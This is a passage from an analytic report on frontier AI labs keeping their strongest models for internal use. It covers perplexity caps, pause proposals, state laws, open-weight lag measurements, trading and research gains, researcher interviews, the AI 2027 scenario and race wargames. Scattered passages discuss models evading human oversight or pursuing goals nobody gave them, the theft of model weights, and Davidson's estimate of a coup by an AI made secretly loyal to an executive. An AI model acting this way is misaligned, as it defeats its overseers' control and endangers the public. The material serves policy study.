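|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
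| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

These seemingly small differences accompanied very large changes in what the models could do. Pachocki says that once OpenAI switched to the model at 0.76, answers to old mathematical questions came one after another. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research as soon as 2027, with AI systems quickly finding many better ways to train models. He doubts that safety work would keep up.

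The main objection, which Pachocki concedes, is that a model can become much more capable while its perplexity stays the same. Training a model to reason at length before answering greatly increased what it could do but didn't lower its perplexity. A developer that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its model in private, with reinforcement learning, better tools or more computing time per question, without breaking the agreement. The other measurements would therefore matter at least as much as perplexity.

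Perplexity figures from different companies can't be compared directly, because developers use different test texts and divide text into tokens differently. Some text is unpredictable, so perplexity can only fall so far, and nobody knows where that floor is. Near it, a very small improvement might correspond to a large gain in ability.

A limit would also give developers a reason to make their models' perplexity look high, whereas companies that publish it today want it to look low. A developer could do this by choosing a test text that its model predicts badly. An outside inspector would therefore need access to the model and a shared text that no developer had chosen.

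If the limit held, it could shorten the leader's advantage. Suppose one developer is at 0.72, a rival is at 0.78 and the limit is 0.70. The leader soon has to stop training better predictors, and the rival can catch up in prediction while the leader waits. Pachocki also wants developers to agree, by the time anyone first uses such models, on how to evaluate them and how much to disclose. If those rules covered models used only inside a company, the leader would find it harder to keep such a model secret.

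### Slowing down together or not at all

Anthropic's Dario Amodei had made a related proposal on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate how fast it advances, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Neither company took the second step alone, and it is hard to see how one could, because coordination requires competitors to agree on how quickly to improve their products. Competition law often forbids such agreements, so the companies would probably need a government's permission. Evaluators are easier to arrange, and they could tell the public or the government that a strong internal model exists, but knowing about Halden's secret model wouldn't have let anyone else use it.

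In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* that called for a ban on developing AI that greatly outperforms people at almost all mental work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such a system would be safe and the public strongly supported building it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In the institute's own poll of American adults, 64 per cent said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever.

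This would count as prevention while it lasted, because it covers developing a system as well as selling it. But answering a poll requires no sacrifice, and most of the people who would have to stop did not sign. Trump's June order illustrates another problem for the proposal. Its first section promises not to stifle the AI industry with "overly burdensome regulation", and it gives American dominance in AI as a goal. A government with that goal has a reason to restrict its rivals' access to a powerful system but not its own.

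### What the law requires when nothing is for sale

Existing laws regulate developers' internal use of their own models mainly by requiring developers to provide information. Kwon and Casper compared these laws in January 2026. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, have almost the same rules on internal use. A large developer must publish an account of how it assesses catastrophic risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must review those assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law specifies how much use is extensive.

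The two states differ in how they would find out about a problem. California gives a developer 15 days to report a serious safety incident and New York gives it 72 hours, but both require a report within 24 hours if people may be about to die or suffer serious injury. California also protects certain employees who report dangers, but New York doesn't. New York makes large developers register every two years. Registration shows officials which companies to watch, but not what models those companies have.

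Kwon and Casper think the European Union's AI Act covers a company's internal use of its models. Even if it does, officials would mostly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures, because the detailed report on what a model can do isn't due until the company puts the model on the market.

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in these rules. It is often unclear whether the rules cover internal use. They also assume that a model changes little between assessments, but a company can retrain an internal model every day. A model assessed in January may be much more capable by March after a series of small changes, even if the company judged each one too small to report. Finally, officials have no independent way to learn which internal models exist. A proposed federal law would let them demand a model's code and weights, but they would first need to know whom to ask.

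If Halden were a large Californian developer, it would have to send the state about four confidential summaries during its secret year. They would cover the risk of catastrophe, so they wouldn't have to mention Halden's battery patents or its lead over competitors. The state would have no routine way to check them. Meeting these duties would make a disaster less likely, but Halden could still be the only one profiting from the model for the whole year.

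METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models, had criticised the emphasis on release a year earlier. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that testing before a sale makes sense for cars and toys, which mainly endanger their buyers, but that a powerful AI model can cause harm while it is still inside the company. Employees can misuse it, it can pursue goals that nobody gave it, and thieves can steal its weights even if the company has stopped using it.

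METR accepts that tests before release prevent many harms. But it also wants developers to test models before employees use them widely, and to forecast what a model will be able to do before they train it. It wants developers to tell the public about dangerous abilities in unreleased models, partly because it thinks a few people shouldn't be able to decide in secret how to use such systems.

Its criticism applies to the June executive order. The government's 30 days are the 30 days before a developer plans to give a model to partners, so they never begin for a model that the developer doesn't plan to share. The developer could still ask officials to assess such a model, but would have little reason to if it wanted to keep the model secret.

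### Delay, and who had to wait

None of the 2026 interventions amounted to prevention. OpenAI's September pause came closest, because it restricted the company's own use of its best models as well as their training, but it applied only to OpenAI and would end when OpenAI was satisfied. The August pauses delayed future models. The June order and the GPT-5.6 preview delayed public access, so for a time only the developers and a few government-approved organisations had the models.

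The public record probably omits some cases of restraint, because a company that decides not to train a model has nothing to release. Anthropic, for example, mentioned only briefly that it had delayed pretraining a model to improve security. Such decisions could add up to long delays, but they wouldn't prevent anything unless every other developer made them too.

The June order is the best evidence that a government could do more. It took effect within hours and barred even some of the company's own employees. A similar order might bar all of them, if officials found the legal authority. But the government lifted this one after 18 days, and an order against an American company wouldn't stop a developer in China. The government would also have to give up a system that its own agencies might want.

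Delays meant to protect the public can also lengthen the time that a developer has a model mostly to itself. OpenAI's staff could use GPT-5.6 for 13 more days before it went on sale, while most customers could not. A delay that short matters little if the model only helps programmers work somewhat faster, but if it doubled its developer's research ability every month, that ability would grow by about a third before the public had access.

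## How long a lead lasts and what it has been worth

OpenAI's staff had 13 extra days with GPT-5.6, a short time compared with the months most other developers need to match a leading model. Researchers have measured the delay in matching leading models in several ways, and economists have estimated what early users of AI earned in financial markets. The gain in AI research is harder to estimate because nearly all the figures come from the developers themselves.

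### How far behind the free models are

From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. Epoch combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. For each day, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model available that day and found the most recent date when the world's best model wasn't significantly better. The lag is the time since that date.

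The average lag depends on how catching up is defined. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It used a generous standard, counting an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of those recalculations. When Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the average lag rose to six months.

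Even six months can understate how long a developer stays ahead. OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150.0, on 7 August 2025. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that scored 151.6, on 20 April 2026, almost eight and a half months later. But under Epoch's stricter standard the lag on that day was only about five months, because Epoch counts from the release of the first closed model that Kimi could not match. That was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025. Epoch's method measures how out of date the best open-weight model is, but OpenAI would want to know how long it had before anyone could download a model as good as GPT-5.

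Public tests may also make open-weight models look better than they are, since developers can tune their models to do well on those tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also mentions that private tests may make open-weight models look worse than they are, because testers often use outside companies to host the models, and those companies may run them badly.

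The lag varies with the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about seven months for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, and six to seven months for hacking as of October 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched GPT-5.4 after only 3.4 months. But GLM-5.2 was still well behind the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scoring 51 on that index to Fable's 60.

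### Four to seven months in hacking

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how well models can break into computers. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the strongest open-weight model tested was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. It was four to seven months behind the closed models, depending on the test.

The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a code, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated company networks that a model must attack without human help. One requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far through it as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence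 because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and because a model may get stuck if it is bad at long projects rather than at hacking.

In 2025 AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months, so open-weight models seem to have been catching up. But AISI warns that this doesn't predict how soon they will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but much less capable than the strongest closed American models.

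The copies are also cheaper to run. AISI estimates that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model was weaker on these networks. When an equal open-weight model arrives, the first holder therefore loses its exclusive access and may also have to cut its prices.

### Adding the months in secret

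Epoch and AISI both count from a closed model's release, so their figures leave out months like Halden's secret year. The full lead also depends on how long the follower used its own model before publishing it:

full lead = published lag + leader's months of private use − follower's months of private use

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and customers could buy Fable 5, a newer model of the same class, from 9 June. If an open-weight model had matched Fable 5 on 9 November, which is within AISI's range, the lag between the public releases would have been five months. Anthropic's staff had a model of that class three and a half months before customers did, so their lead would have been eight and a half months. If the follower had used its own model for a month before publishing it, the lead would have been seven and a half months.

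The lead over OpenAI was much shorter. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the other model that AISI singled out, on 23 April.

| Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 goes on sale, 9 June | Open-weight equal, 9 November (hypothetical) | 5 months |
| Anthropic's staff get Mythos Preview, 24 February | Open-weight equal, 9 November (hypothetical) | 8½ months |
| Anthropic's staff get Mythos Preview, 24 February | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, 23 April | 2 months |

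If the two models were roughly equal, Anthropic led OpenAI by at most two months, and by less if OpenAI's staff had been using GPT-5.5 before its release. The same company can therefore be eight months ahead of the public and a few weeks ahead of its closest competitor. It has the full eight months to find flaws in other people's software, but only a few weeks' lead in the race to build a better model.

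### Copying and stealing

Rivals can shorten these periods by distillation. Anthropic's complaint about 16 million exchanges with Claude suggests that some do so on a large scale, but it doesn't show how many months they saved. They would have needed to collect Claude's answers, train a model on them and test the result. None of this can start before outsiders have access to the leading model, so distillation shortens only the published lag.

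Distillation may also work poorly for abilities that the developer withholds. AISI and CAISI tested how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 could turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model so far but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, and suggests that distillation may explain the gap. A model trained on another model's answers would learn least about subjects the other refuses to discuss, and American developers block many requests for attacks. Moonshot's having less computing power could also explain the gap.

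Theft of the weights would end exclusive use much faster. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024, Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked one of its models. In both cases the weights had already left the developer's computers. Anthropic's Glasswing partners could use Mythos Preview but didn't receive its weights, so they couldn't have leaked it this way.

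Thieves have also taken information from inside leading companies. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied more than a thousand files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. He started in 2022, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. In 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology. The company told its employees but not the public, and the New York Times reported the breach more than a year later. These thefts didn't give anyone a leading model to run, but they could have saved a rival some research.

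A thief who wants an advantage will keep the theft secret, so the developer may believe it is the only holder when there are two, and the public still has nothing. Carelessness can also expose a model, as when a government staffer leaked access to xAI's internal models. Public records can't show how often theft or leaks happen, so the measured lags are best treated as what a developer can expect if its security holds.

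### What a private GPT-4 would have earned

Finance is one of the few fields where researchers can put a price on knowing something early. Lopez-Lira and Tang (*Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, 2023) gave language models news headlines about 4,123 American companies and asked whether each was good, bad or neutral for the company's share price. The headlines dated from October 2021 to May 2024, after the training data for their version of GPT-4 ended, so the model couldn't have memorised what happened next.

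Share prices usually moved in the direction GPT-4 predicted as soon as the news came out, too quickly for anyone to profit. But they often kept drifting the same way for another day or two. An investor who bought the shares with good news and bet against those with bad news would have earned an average of 0.34 per cent a day before costs.

The investor would have had to trade every day to reach that figure, and trading costs of 0.34 per cent a day would have wiped out the profit. The drift was also strongest in small companies, whose share prices move when somebody buys a lot of shares. Lopez-Lira and Tang think only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could have used the strategy.

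They also calculated its Sharpe ratio, which is an investment's average return, usually minus the return on a safe asset, divided by how much its returns vary. A higher ratio means more profit for the risk taken.

| Period | Sharpe ratio of the GPT-4 strategy |
|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 |
| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 |

Nobody could have earned the 2021 return with GPT-4, because OpenAI didn't finish pretraining it until about August 2022. The early figures therefore estimate what GPT-4 would have been worth to someone who alone had it, while the 2024 figure shows what it was worth after everyone could buy access. By this comparison, the private holder would have earned about five times as much for the same risk.

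But some of the fall must have had other causes, because the ratio had already dropped to 3.68 in 2022, and OpenAI didn't launch ChatGPT until 30 November of that year. The 6.54 also covers only three months, which might have been unusually good. Lopez-Lira and Tang call the link between wider use and lower returns suggestive.

Their comparison of models is less affected by this problem, because all the models were tested on the same market. Over the whole period, the strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 2.97 with GPT-4 and 1.66 with GPT-3.5, and it lost money with most of the simplest models. Someone who had GPT-4 while the rest of the market had GPT-3.5 would have had a considerable advantage, at least before trading costs.

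### Hedge funds that adopted AI early

Hedge funds, which invest for rich people and institutions, had real money at stake. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, wanted to know whether the funds that used tools like ChatGPT earned more. Funds rarely disclose this, so the economists inferred it from their trades in three steps:

1. They measured how much of a fund's trading they could explain with ordinary financial data about companies.
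2. They added ChatGPT's reading of what managers had told investors on conference calls, and measured how much more of the trading they could explain.
3. They treated the increase as the fund's reliance on AI, and compared the returns of funds with high and low reliance before and after such tools became available.

By this measure, 21 per cent of hedge funds had adopted generative AI in 2022 and nearly 60 per cent in 2024. After adjusting for risk, a fund at the 75th percentile of reliance on AI earned 2 to 4 percentage points a year more than one at the 25th. The gain was 1.8 to 3.5 points in a May 2025 draft of the study by Sheng and colleagues, and 3 to 5 points in an abstract by Sheng.

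A fund might trade as ChatGPT would recommend without using it, for example because its analysts interpret the same calls well. Sheng and colleagues checked their measure by surveying fund managers, whose answers matched it fairly well. They also found larger gains at funds that had hired AI specialists before ChatGPT came out. This makes it more likely that the tools mattered, but those funds may also have been improving in other ways.

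Small or young hedge funds and other investment companies got no significant benefit from the same tools. Anyone could buy access to ChatGPT, but the hedge funds that did benefit also had better data and staff who knew how to use it. A developer that kept a model private would have exclusive use of it but might not have the traders.

### How trading advantages fade

Such an advantage can fade over time. *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, by Shuang Chen, Clemens Sialm and David Xu, examines hedge funds that used machine learning to predict prices. Most of these funds began before tools like ChatGPT existed. They beat other funds by about 0.5 percentage points a month before 2017, but in later years the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), a summary by the US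 National Bureau of Economic Research.

Early adopters lost their advantage along with everyone else, despite their first few years with the technology. The cause probably wasn't that the funds had all started making the same trades, because their returns moved together less than those of other hedge funds did. Perhaps their competitors got better, or other investors' trading removed the pricing errors that had made the profits possible.

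The finding is consistent with Sheng and colleagues' results, since a new technology can bring a new advantage after an old one has gone. The funds that Chen, Sialm and Xu studied mostly trade on broad economic trends, whereas ChatGPT was useful mainly for analysing particular companies.

Publishing a profitable method reduces its value but doesn't usually destroy it. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) examined 97 signals that academics had claimed could predict share returns, such as a company's size or its recent performance. It compared each signal's returns over three periods: the one covered by the original study's data, the years between the end of that data and publication, and the years after publication.

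McLean and Pontiff found that the average signal earned 0.58 per cent a month in the original data. Returns were 26 per cent lower between the end of that data and publication, partly because some of the original findings were flukes. After publication they were 58 per cent lower than in the original data. If 74 of every 100 dollars of the original return were real, publication removed 32 of those 74, or about 43 per cent. More of the return survived where trading was difficult or risky.

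Their data end in 2013, and traders now probably react to a published signal much faster. Even so, their result is a reason to doubt the earlier worked example's simplifying assumption that a developer's gains end as soon as a rival has an equal model. If the developer kept about half its monthly trading profit after a rival caught up, it would have less reason to fear that happening and could publish or sell sooner.

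### The size of the trading profits

A fund with $10 billion that earned an extra 3 per cent a year would make about $100 million from a four-month lead. That would be a welcome gain for its investors, but it would pay for only a small part of a frontier developer's chips. The developer in the earlier worked example gained $2 billion a month by using its model in secret. It would have to invest $800 billion to gain that much from an extra 3 per cent a year.

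The machine-learning funds had a larger advantage at their best, but at 0.5 per cent a month the developer would still need to invest $400 billion. Those funds together held about $12 billion in 2024. Trading hundreds of billions would move prices, which would remove much of the advantage. A bet of the kind Hirshleifer described might bring in more at one time, but it works only once for each surprise.

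Trading profits of the size seen so far therefore couldn't replace the revenue from selling a model, though they would be a useful extra.

### What the developers report about research

A developer could gain more by using its model to build a better one. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September the company estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge who had led it.

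The same month, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still chose what to work on. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting between four and eight hours had needed a person to intervene.

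All of these figures are self-reported, and outsiders can't inspect the work they describe. Anthropic has also reported the less flattering result that it had seen no sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress.

A developer can have an impressive share of automated work and still progress only somewhat faster. Suppose AI takes over a fraction s of the work and finishes its part instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. The work then takes 1 − s of the time it used to, so the pace rises to

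1 / (1 − s)

times what it was. If AI took over 26 per cent of the work, the pace would be about 1.35 times the old one. To double the pace, it would have to take over half.

The share of code that AI writes is even less informative, because researchers also plan experiments, wait for them to finish and interpret the results. If writing code took a quarter of their time and AI did 80 per cent of it instantly, they would save a fifth of their time and work 1.25 times as fast.

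These estimates could be too high or too low. They ignore the time people spend supervising the AI and waiting for computers, and some of the work Claude leads may be work that nobody would otherwise have done. They also leave out Claude's help with the 74 per cent of the work that people lead. But they show how Anthropic's figures can all be right.

### What a four-month lead would buy

The same formula shows how much research a developer could do during a four-month lead. The last column gives the number of months that research would have taken without AI.

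| Share of work AI takes over | Pace of research | Research done in four months |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times | 5.4 months' worth |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 months' worth |
| 75% | 4 times | 16 months' worth |
| 90% | 10 times | 40 months' worth |

At 26 per cent, the developer would gain about six weeks over a rival that used no AI. Its actual rivals have their own models. If a rival's model did 20 per cent of the work, the rival would do five months' worth of research in the same period, and the developer would gain only 12 days. That could be enough time to release a product first, but not to dominate an industry.

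Doubling the length of the lead to eight months would only double the gain, to 24 days. If the leader's model took over 90 per cent of the work while the rival's stayed at 20 per cent, the leader would gain 35 months' worth of research in the original four months. The figures to track are the pace of research inside the leading company and how much of that pace its rivals can match, because even a long lead is worth little while they work at nearly the same speed.

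Anthropic's estimate rose by about 25 percentage points in six months. Two more increases of that size would take it to about 76 per cent by August 2027, which would mean four times the old pace if the formula held. Extrapolating from two readings is risky, and the work that people still lead is probably harder to automate. Experiments also need computing power, which may limit the pace however much of the thinking AI does, as Erdil and Barnett argue.

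A lead of a few months can be worth more in hacking, because a flaw found in that time may stay useful for years, as the one behind EternalBlue did. Competing models would probably find many of the same flaws once they caught up, but a spy agency with the leading model would already have read its targets' messages.

Attackers don't always need the best model, though. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six versions of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. A better private model could find flaws that nobody knew about, but for an attack like this it would have had little advantage over a model that anyone can download for free.

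### From ordinary gains to a transformative one

These measurements all concern models that make people somewhat more productive, and a much better model may bring disproportionately larger gains. In the table, automating the first half of the work doubles the pace of research, and raising the automated share from 75 to 90 per cent multiplies the pace by 2.5. A developer could report modest gains for years and then very large ones after a few more improvements of the same size.

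Lopez-Lira and Tang found something similar in trading. Simple models such as GPT-2 had no significant ability to predict how prices would drift after the news, and in their theory a model must reach a minimum level of capability before it can make a profit. A fund that tested GPT-2 and found it useless would have learned very little about what GPT-4 could do.

The hedge funds' competitors could also buy the same tools, so the funds' results measure how well they used a shared technology. Exclusive use of a much stronger one might have been worth far more. The estimate for a private GPT-4 is closer to exclusive use, but it covers only one use of a model that developers surpassed long ago.

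Even a far better system couldn't earn more from perfect predictions than other investors stand to lose. A much more valuable model would also attract more thieves and give rivals a stronger reason to catch up, so the gap of months that Epoch and AISI measured for ordinary models might not apply to it.

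## What AI researchers and forecasters expect

This section relies on informed guesses by people who build AI models or have tried to work out in detail what comes next, because tests of existing models can't show what a company would do with a far better one. Some made their guesses in interviews, others in a written scenario or role-playing games, and one researcher roughly estimated the chance of a coup.

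### Seventeen of 25, or ten of 20

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in 2025 and asked what companies would do with systems that could significantly speed up AI research. Seven of the researchers worked for a frontier developer and four had left one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked for nonprofits.

According to the paper's summary, 17 of the 25 expected AI companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for themselves, out of public view. The main text gives a separate result for the 20 who gave a clear answer about whether companies would release models able to do AI research. Ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave a mixed answer.

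The 17 expected a trend, which could continue while companies still sold much of what they built. Someone who thinks a company will keep its best model and sell a weaker one could be among the 17 and still give a mixed answer about release. Participants generally used "internal" to mean only that the public and paying customers wouldn't get the model, so the government still might.

Even so, the figures are not fully consistent. Adding all six mixed answers to the ten gives only 16, so at least one of the 17 either expected public release or gave no clear answer about it. The paper doesn't explain how the 17 were counted. Its summary also lists power concentration among the most frequent concerns, although in the main text it appears in only six transcripts, while other concerns appear in 17 or 18. Ten out of 20 is therefore a safer figure to use than 17.

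That result is also rough. Field and colleagues found seven participants through published papers on subjects such as self-improving AI, eight through related conference workshops and ten through personal contacts and recommendations, so people who had already thought about the subject were more likely to take part. Even if the 20 had been a random sample, the share of all researchers who agreed with half of them could easily have been anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent.

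The AI system Claude sorted the transcripts into the three positions. One human researcher created the categories for the participants' reasons. Nobody checked whether a second person would have made the same choices.

### Why they expected secrecy or release

The table shows how many of the 25 transcripts contained each argument.

| Expected outcome | Argument | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Companies keep the model | Selling it would help competitors | 12 |
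| Companies keep the model | Computing power is limited | 10 |
| Companies keep the model | Others might copy or misuse it | 6 |
| Companies release the model | They need revenue and investors | 10 |
| Companies release the model | Governments would intervene | 7 |
| Companies release the model | Their culture or business model favours it | 6 |
| Companies release the model | Customers know of valuable specialised uses | 4 |
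| Companies release the model | The secret would get out anyway | 3 |

A startup founder thought secrecy was less likely than people assume, because AI companies need to raise another $20 billion every year. A researcher at a frontier developer pointed out that these companies know much less about every other field than about AI, so they would gain by trading with people who know those fields. Teece's theory of complementary assets leads to the same conclusion.

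The prospect of government intervention is a weak reason to expect general release. One participant expected the FBI to raid a company that kept such a model to itself, while others expected compulsory tests or access for government agencies. Any of these could end a company's exclusive control without giving the public access. When the American government intervened in 2026, it delayed releases.

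Only three transcripts contained the argument that secrets would escape through spies, departing employees or rivals making the same discovery. Yet theft and independent discovery ended most of the historical leads described earlier. The participants may have underestimated how often leads end this way, or thought a company could gain enough before its secrets escaped.

Researchers at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers may be right, because they see progress first. But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and some participants noted that the companies have a reason to exaggerate what they can do. Academics may be discouraged from predicting rapid progress. One student said that raising such ideas could get a person "derided for being a bit of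 a crackpot".

### How the predictions compare with 2026

Whether the predictions came true depends on how much a model must contribute to AI research to count. Field and colleagues defined the systems for participants as "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". Claude wrote most of Anthropic's new code in May 2026, and customers could buy Claude models. By this definition, companies did release such systems, which supports the four who expected public release.

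The ten who expected secrecy may have been thinking of a much stronger system that could replace most researchers. No company has announced such a system, so nobody has yet had to decide whether to sell one.

Participants who gave mixed answers came closest to describing 2026 as a whole. Several companies sold a general model and reserved stronger hacking functions for approved users. But these restrictions mostly concerned hacking and biology, whereas the interviews were about AI research. The companies gave safety and security as their reasons, while participants most often mentioned competitive advantage. A company is unlikely to announce that it is withholding a model to beat its rivals, so its stated reasons are weak evidence about whether it also had that motive.

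A forecasting researcher in the study said that companies keeping many very advanced systems internal would be a sign that AI was about to improve very quickly. By November 2026, employees were describing much stronger models inside Anthropic and OpenAI. But Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress, so internal use alone may be a poor warning sign.

In his essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a country could gain a lasting advantage by locking down its AI companies' secrets and model weights. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that capable AI spread instead. DeepSeek made real technical advances, open-weight models came within months of the best closed ones, and prices collapsed. But Aschenbrenner's argument assumed strict security, and rivals could still train on the leading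 models' answers. The spread of AI therefore shows how short a lead can be without such security, and how long a lead would last under it remains unknown.

### The gap in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario showing how the gap between internal and public models might change from month to month. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. The scenario is based on trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

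The last column of the table shows how many times faster OpenBrain improves its algorithms than it would without AI.

| Date in the scenario | Best model inside OpenBrain | Best OpenBrain model on sale | Pace of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Agent-1 | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Agent-1 | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | Agent-1 | 10 times |
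| August 2027 | Agent-3 | Agent-3-mini | 25 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Agent-3-mini | 50 times |

The scenario AI 2027 imagines a company, OpenBrain, that builds a model called Agent-2 and keeps it from the public. OpenBrain says Agent-2 is too dangerous to release, but it also wants to use the model for its own research. The only people who know everything Agent-2 can do are the team that built it, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen American officials, and Chinese spies. China steals the weights in February 2027, so OpenBrain loses exclusive use of Agent-2 after about a month, while the public still has nothing better than the earlier Agent-1.

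In July, other American companies release models almost as good as the one OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds by selling Agent-3-mini, which is weaker than the Agent-3 model it has used since March but costs a tenth as much to run. This strategy resembles the best plan in the earlier worked example. The public learns of Agent-4 only in October, when a whistleblower leaks an internal memo to the New York Times.

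Even OpenBrain's pace in March is about three times the 1.35 estimated earlier from Anthropic's August 2026 figures, so a few months of private use are worth far more in the scenario.

The authors call the scenario their best guess and don't claim that events will follow it closely. When they published it in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for these events, but that later years were more likely overall. By July 2025 they had pushed back their median forecast for an AI system that outperforms the best human programmers by a year and a half. They also thought progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they described.

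OpenBrain's choices also depend on what kind of company it is. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that Google would be much more likely than OpenAI to use a vastly better model internally and much less likely to sell it to the public. Three of the interviewed researchers who gave mixed answers also expected companies to behave differently from one another. Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to paying customers within two weeks of announcing it, but this doesn't settle whether the critique is right about Google, because nobody outside the company knows when its staff started using the model.

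### Secrecy in 43 games

People may behave differently in a competition than they expect to. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent.

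Each turn represents about two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, such as recruiting researchers or breaking into a rival's computers, and decides which AI technologies to develop. It can keep its actions or its research secret. A facilitator works out the results of all the teams' choices at once, often by rolling dice. The most advanced technology is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

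Players often chose secrecy, and in most games they deceived one another. In one example, a team playing Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance AI until the necessary safety research is complete, then carries on in secret. But theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events in all the games, and a team with a secret project often won or lost depending on whether it could keep hackers out.

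Several teams often reached radically transformative AI on the same final turn. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from getting there first. Occasionally one side gained such an advantage in hacking that the game ended before anyone built the most advanced AI.

The facilitators offered almost every team about to deploy such a system the option to wait because of safety concerns. None of them waited, although many players already knew about the risks. Real companies were more cautious in 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and paused its own training. But those decisions concerned weaker systems, and a team on the last turn of a game gains nothing by waiting and has no real disaster to fear.

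The rules also make ties more likely, because each turn covers about two years and a company nine months ahead can finish on the same turn as its rival. The games therefore can't show what a company would do with a lead of a few months. The three facilitators who supplied the findings helped design the game, ran it and co-wrote the paper, and they filled in their standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. The games are useful for finding tactics people might overlook, such as stealing a secret model on the last turn, but how often something happened in them is a poor estimate of how likely it is in reality.

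### A one in ten chance of a coup

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, put the chance of such a coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, but called the number "very made up". He gave the estimate in the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* and didn't say by what date a coup might happen.

Davidson thinks some of the conditions are fairly likely. A very small number of companies will probably develop superintelligent AI, and their chief executives will probably want somewhat more power. But an executive might balk at something as extreme as making the company's AI secretly loyal to him or her. The plan might also fail, because the secret loyalty would have to spread through many different military systems without anyone noticing. He suggested treating these as two steps with a 40 per cent chance each, which gives

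0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

or 16 per cent, which he considered close enough to his rough figure of 10.

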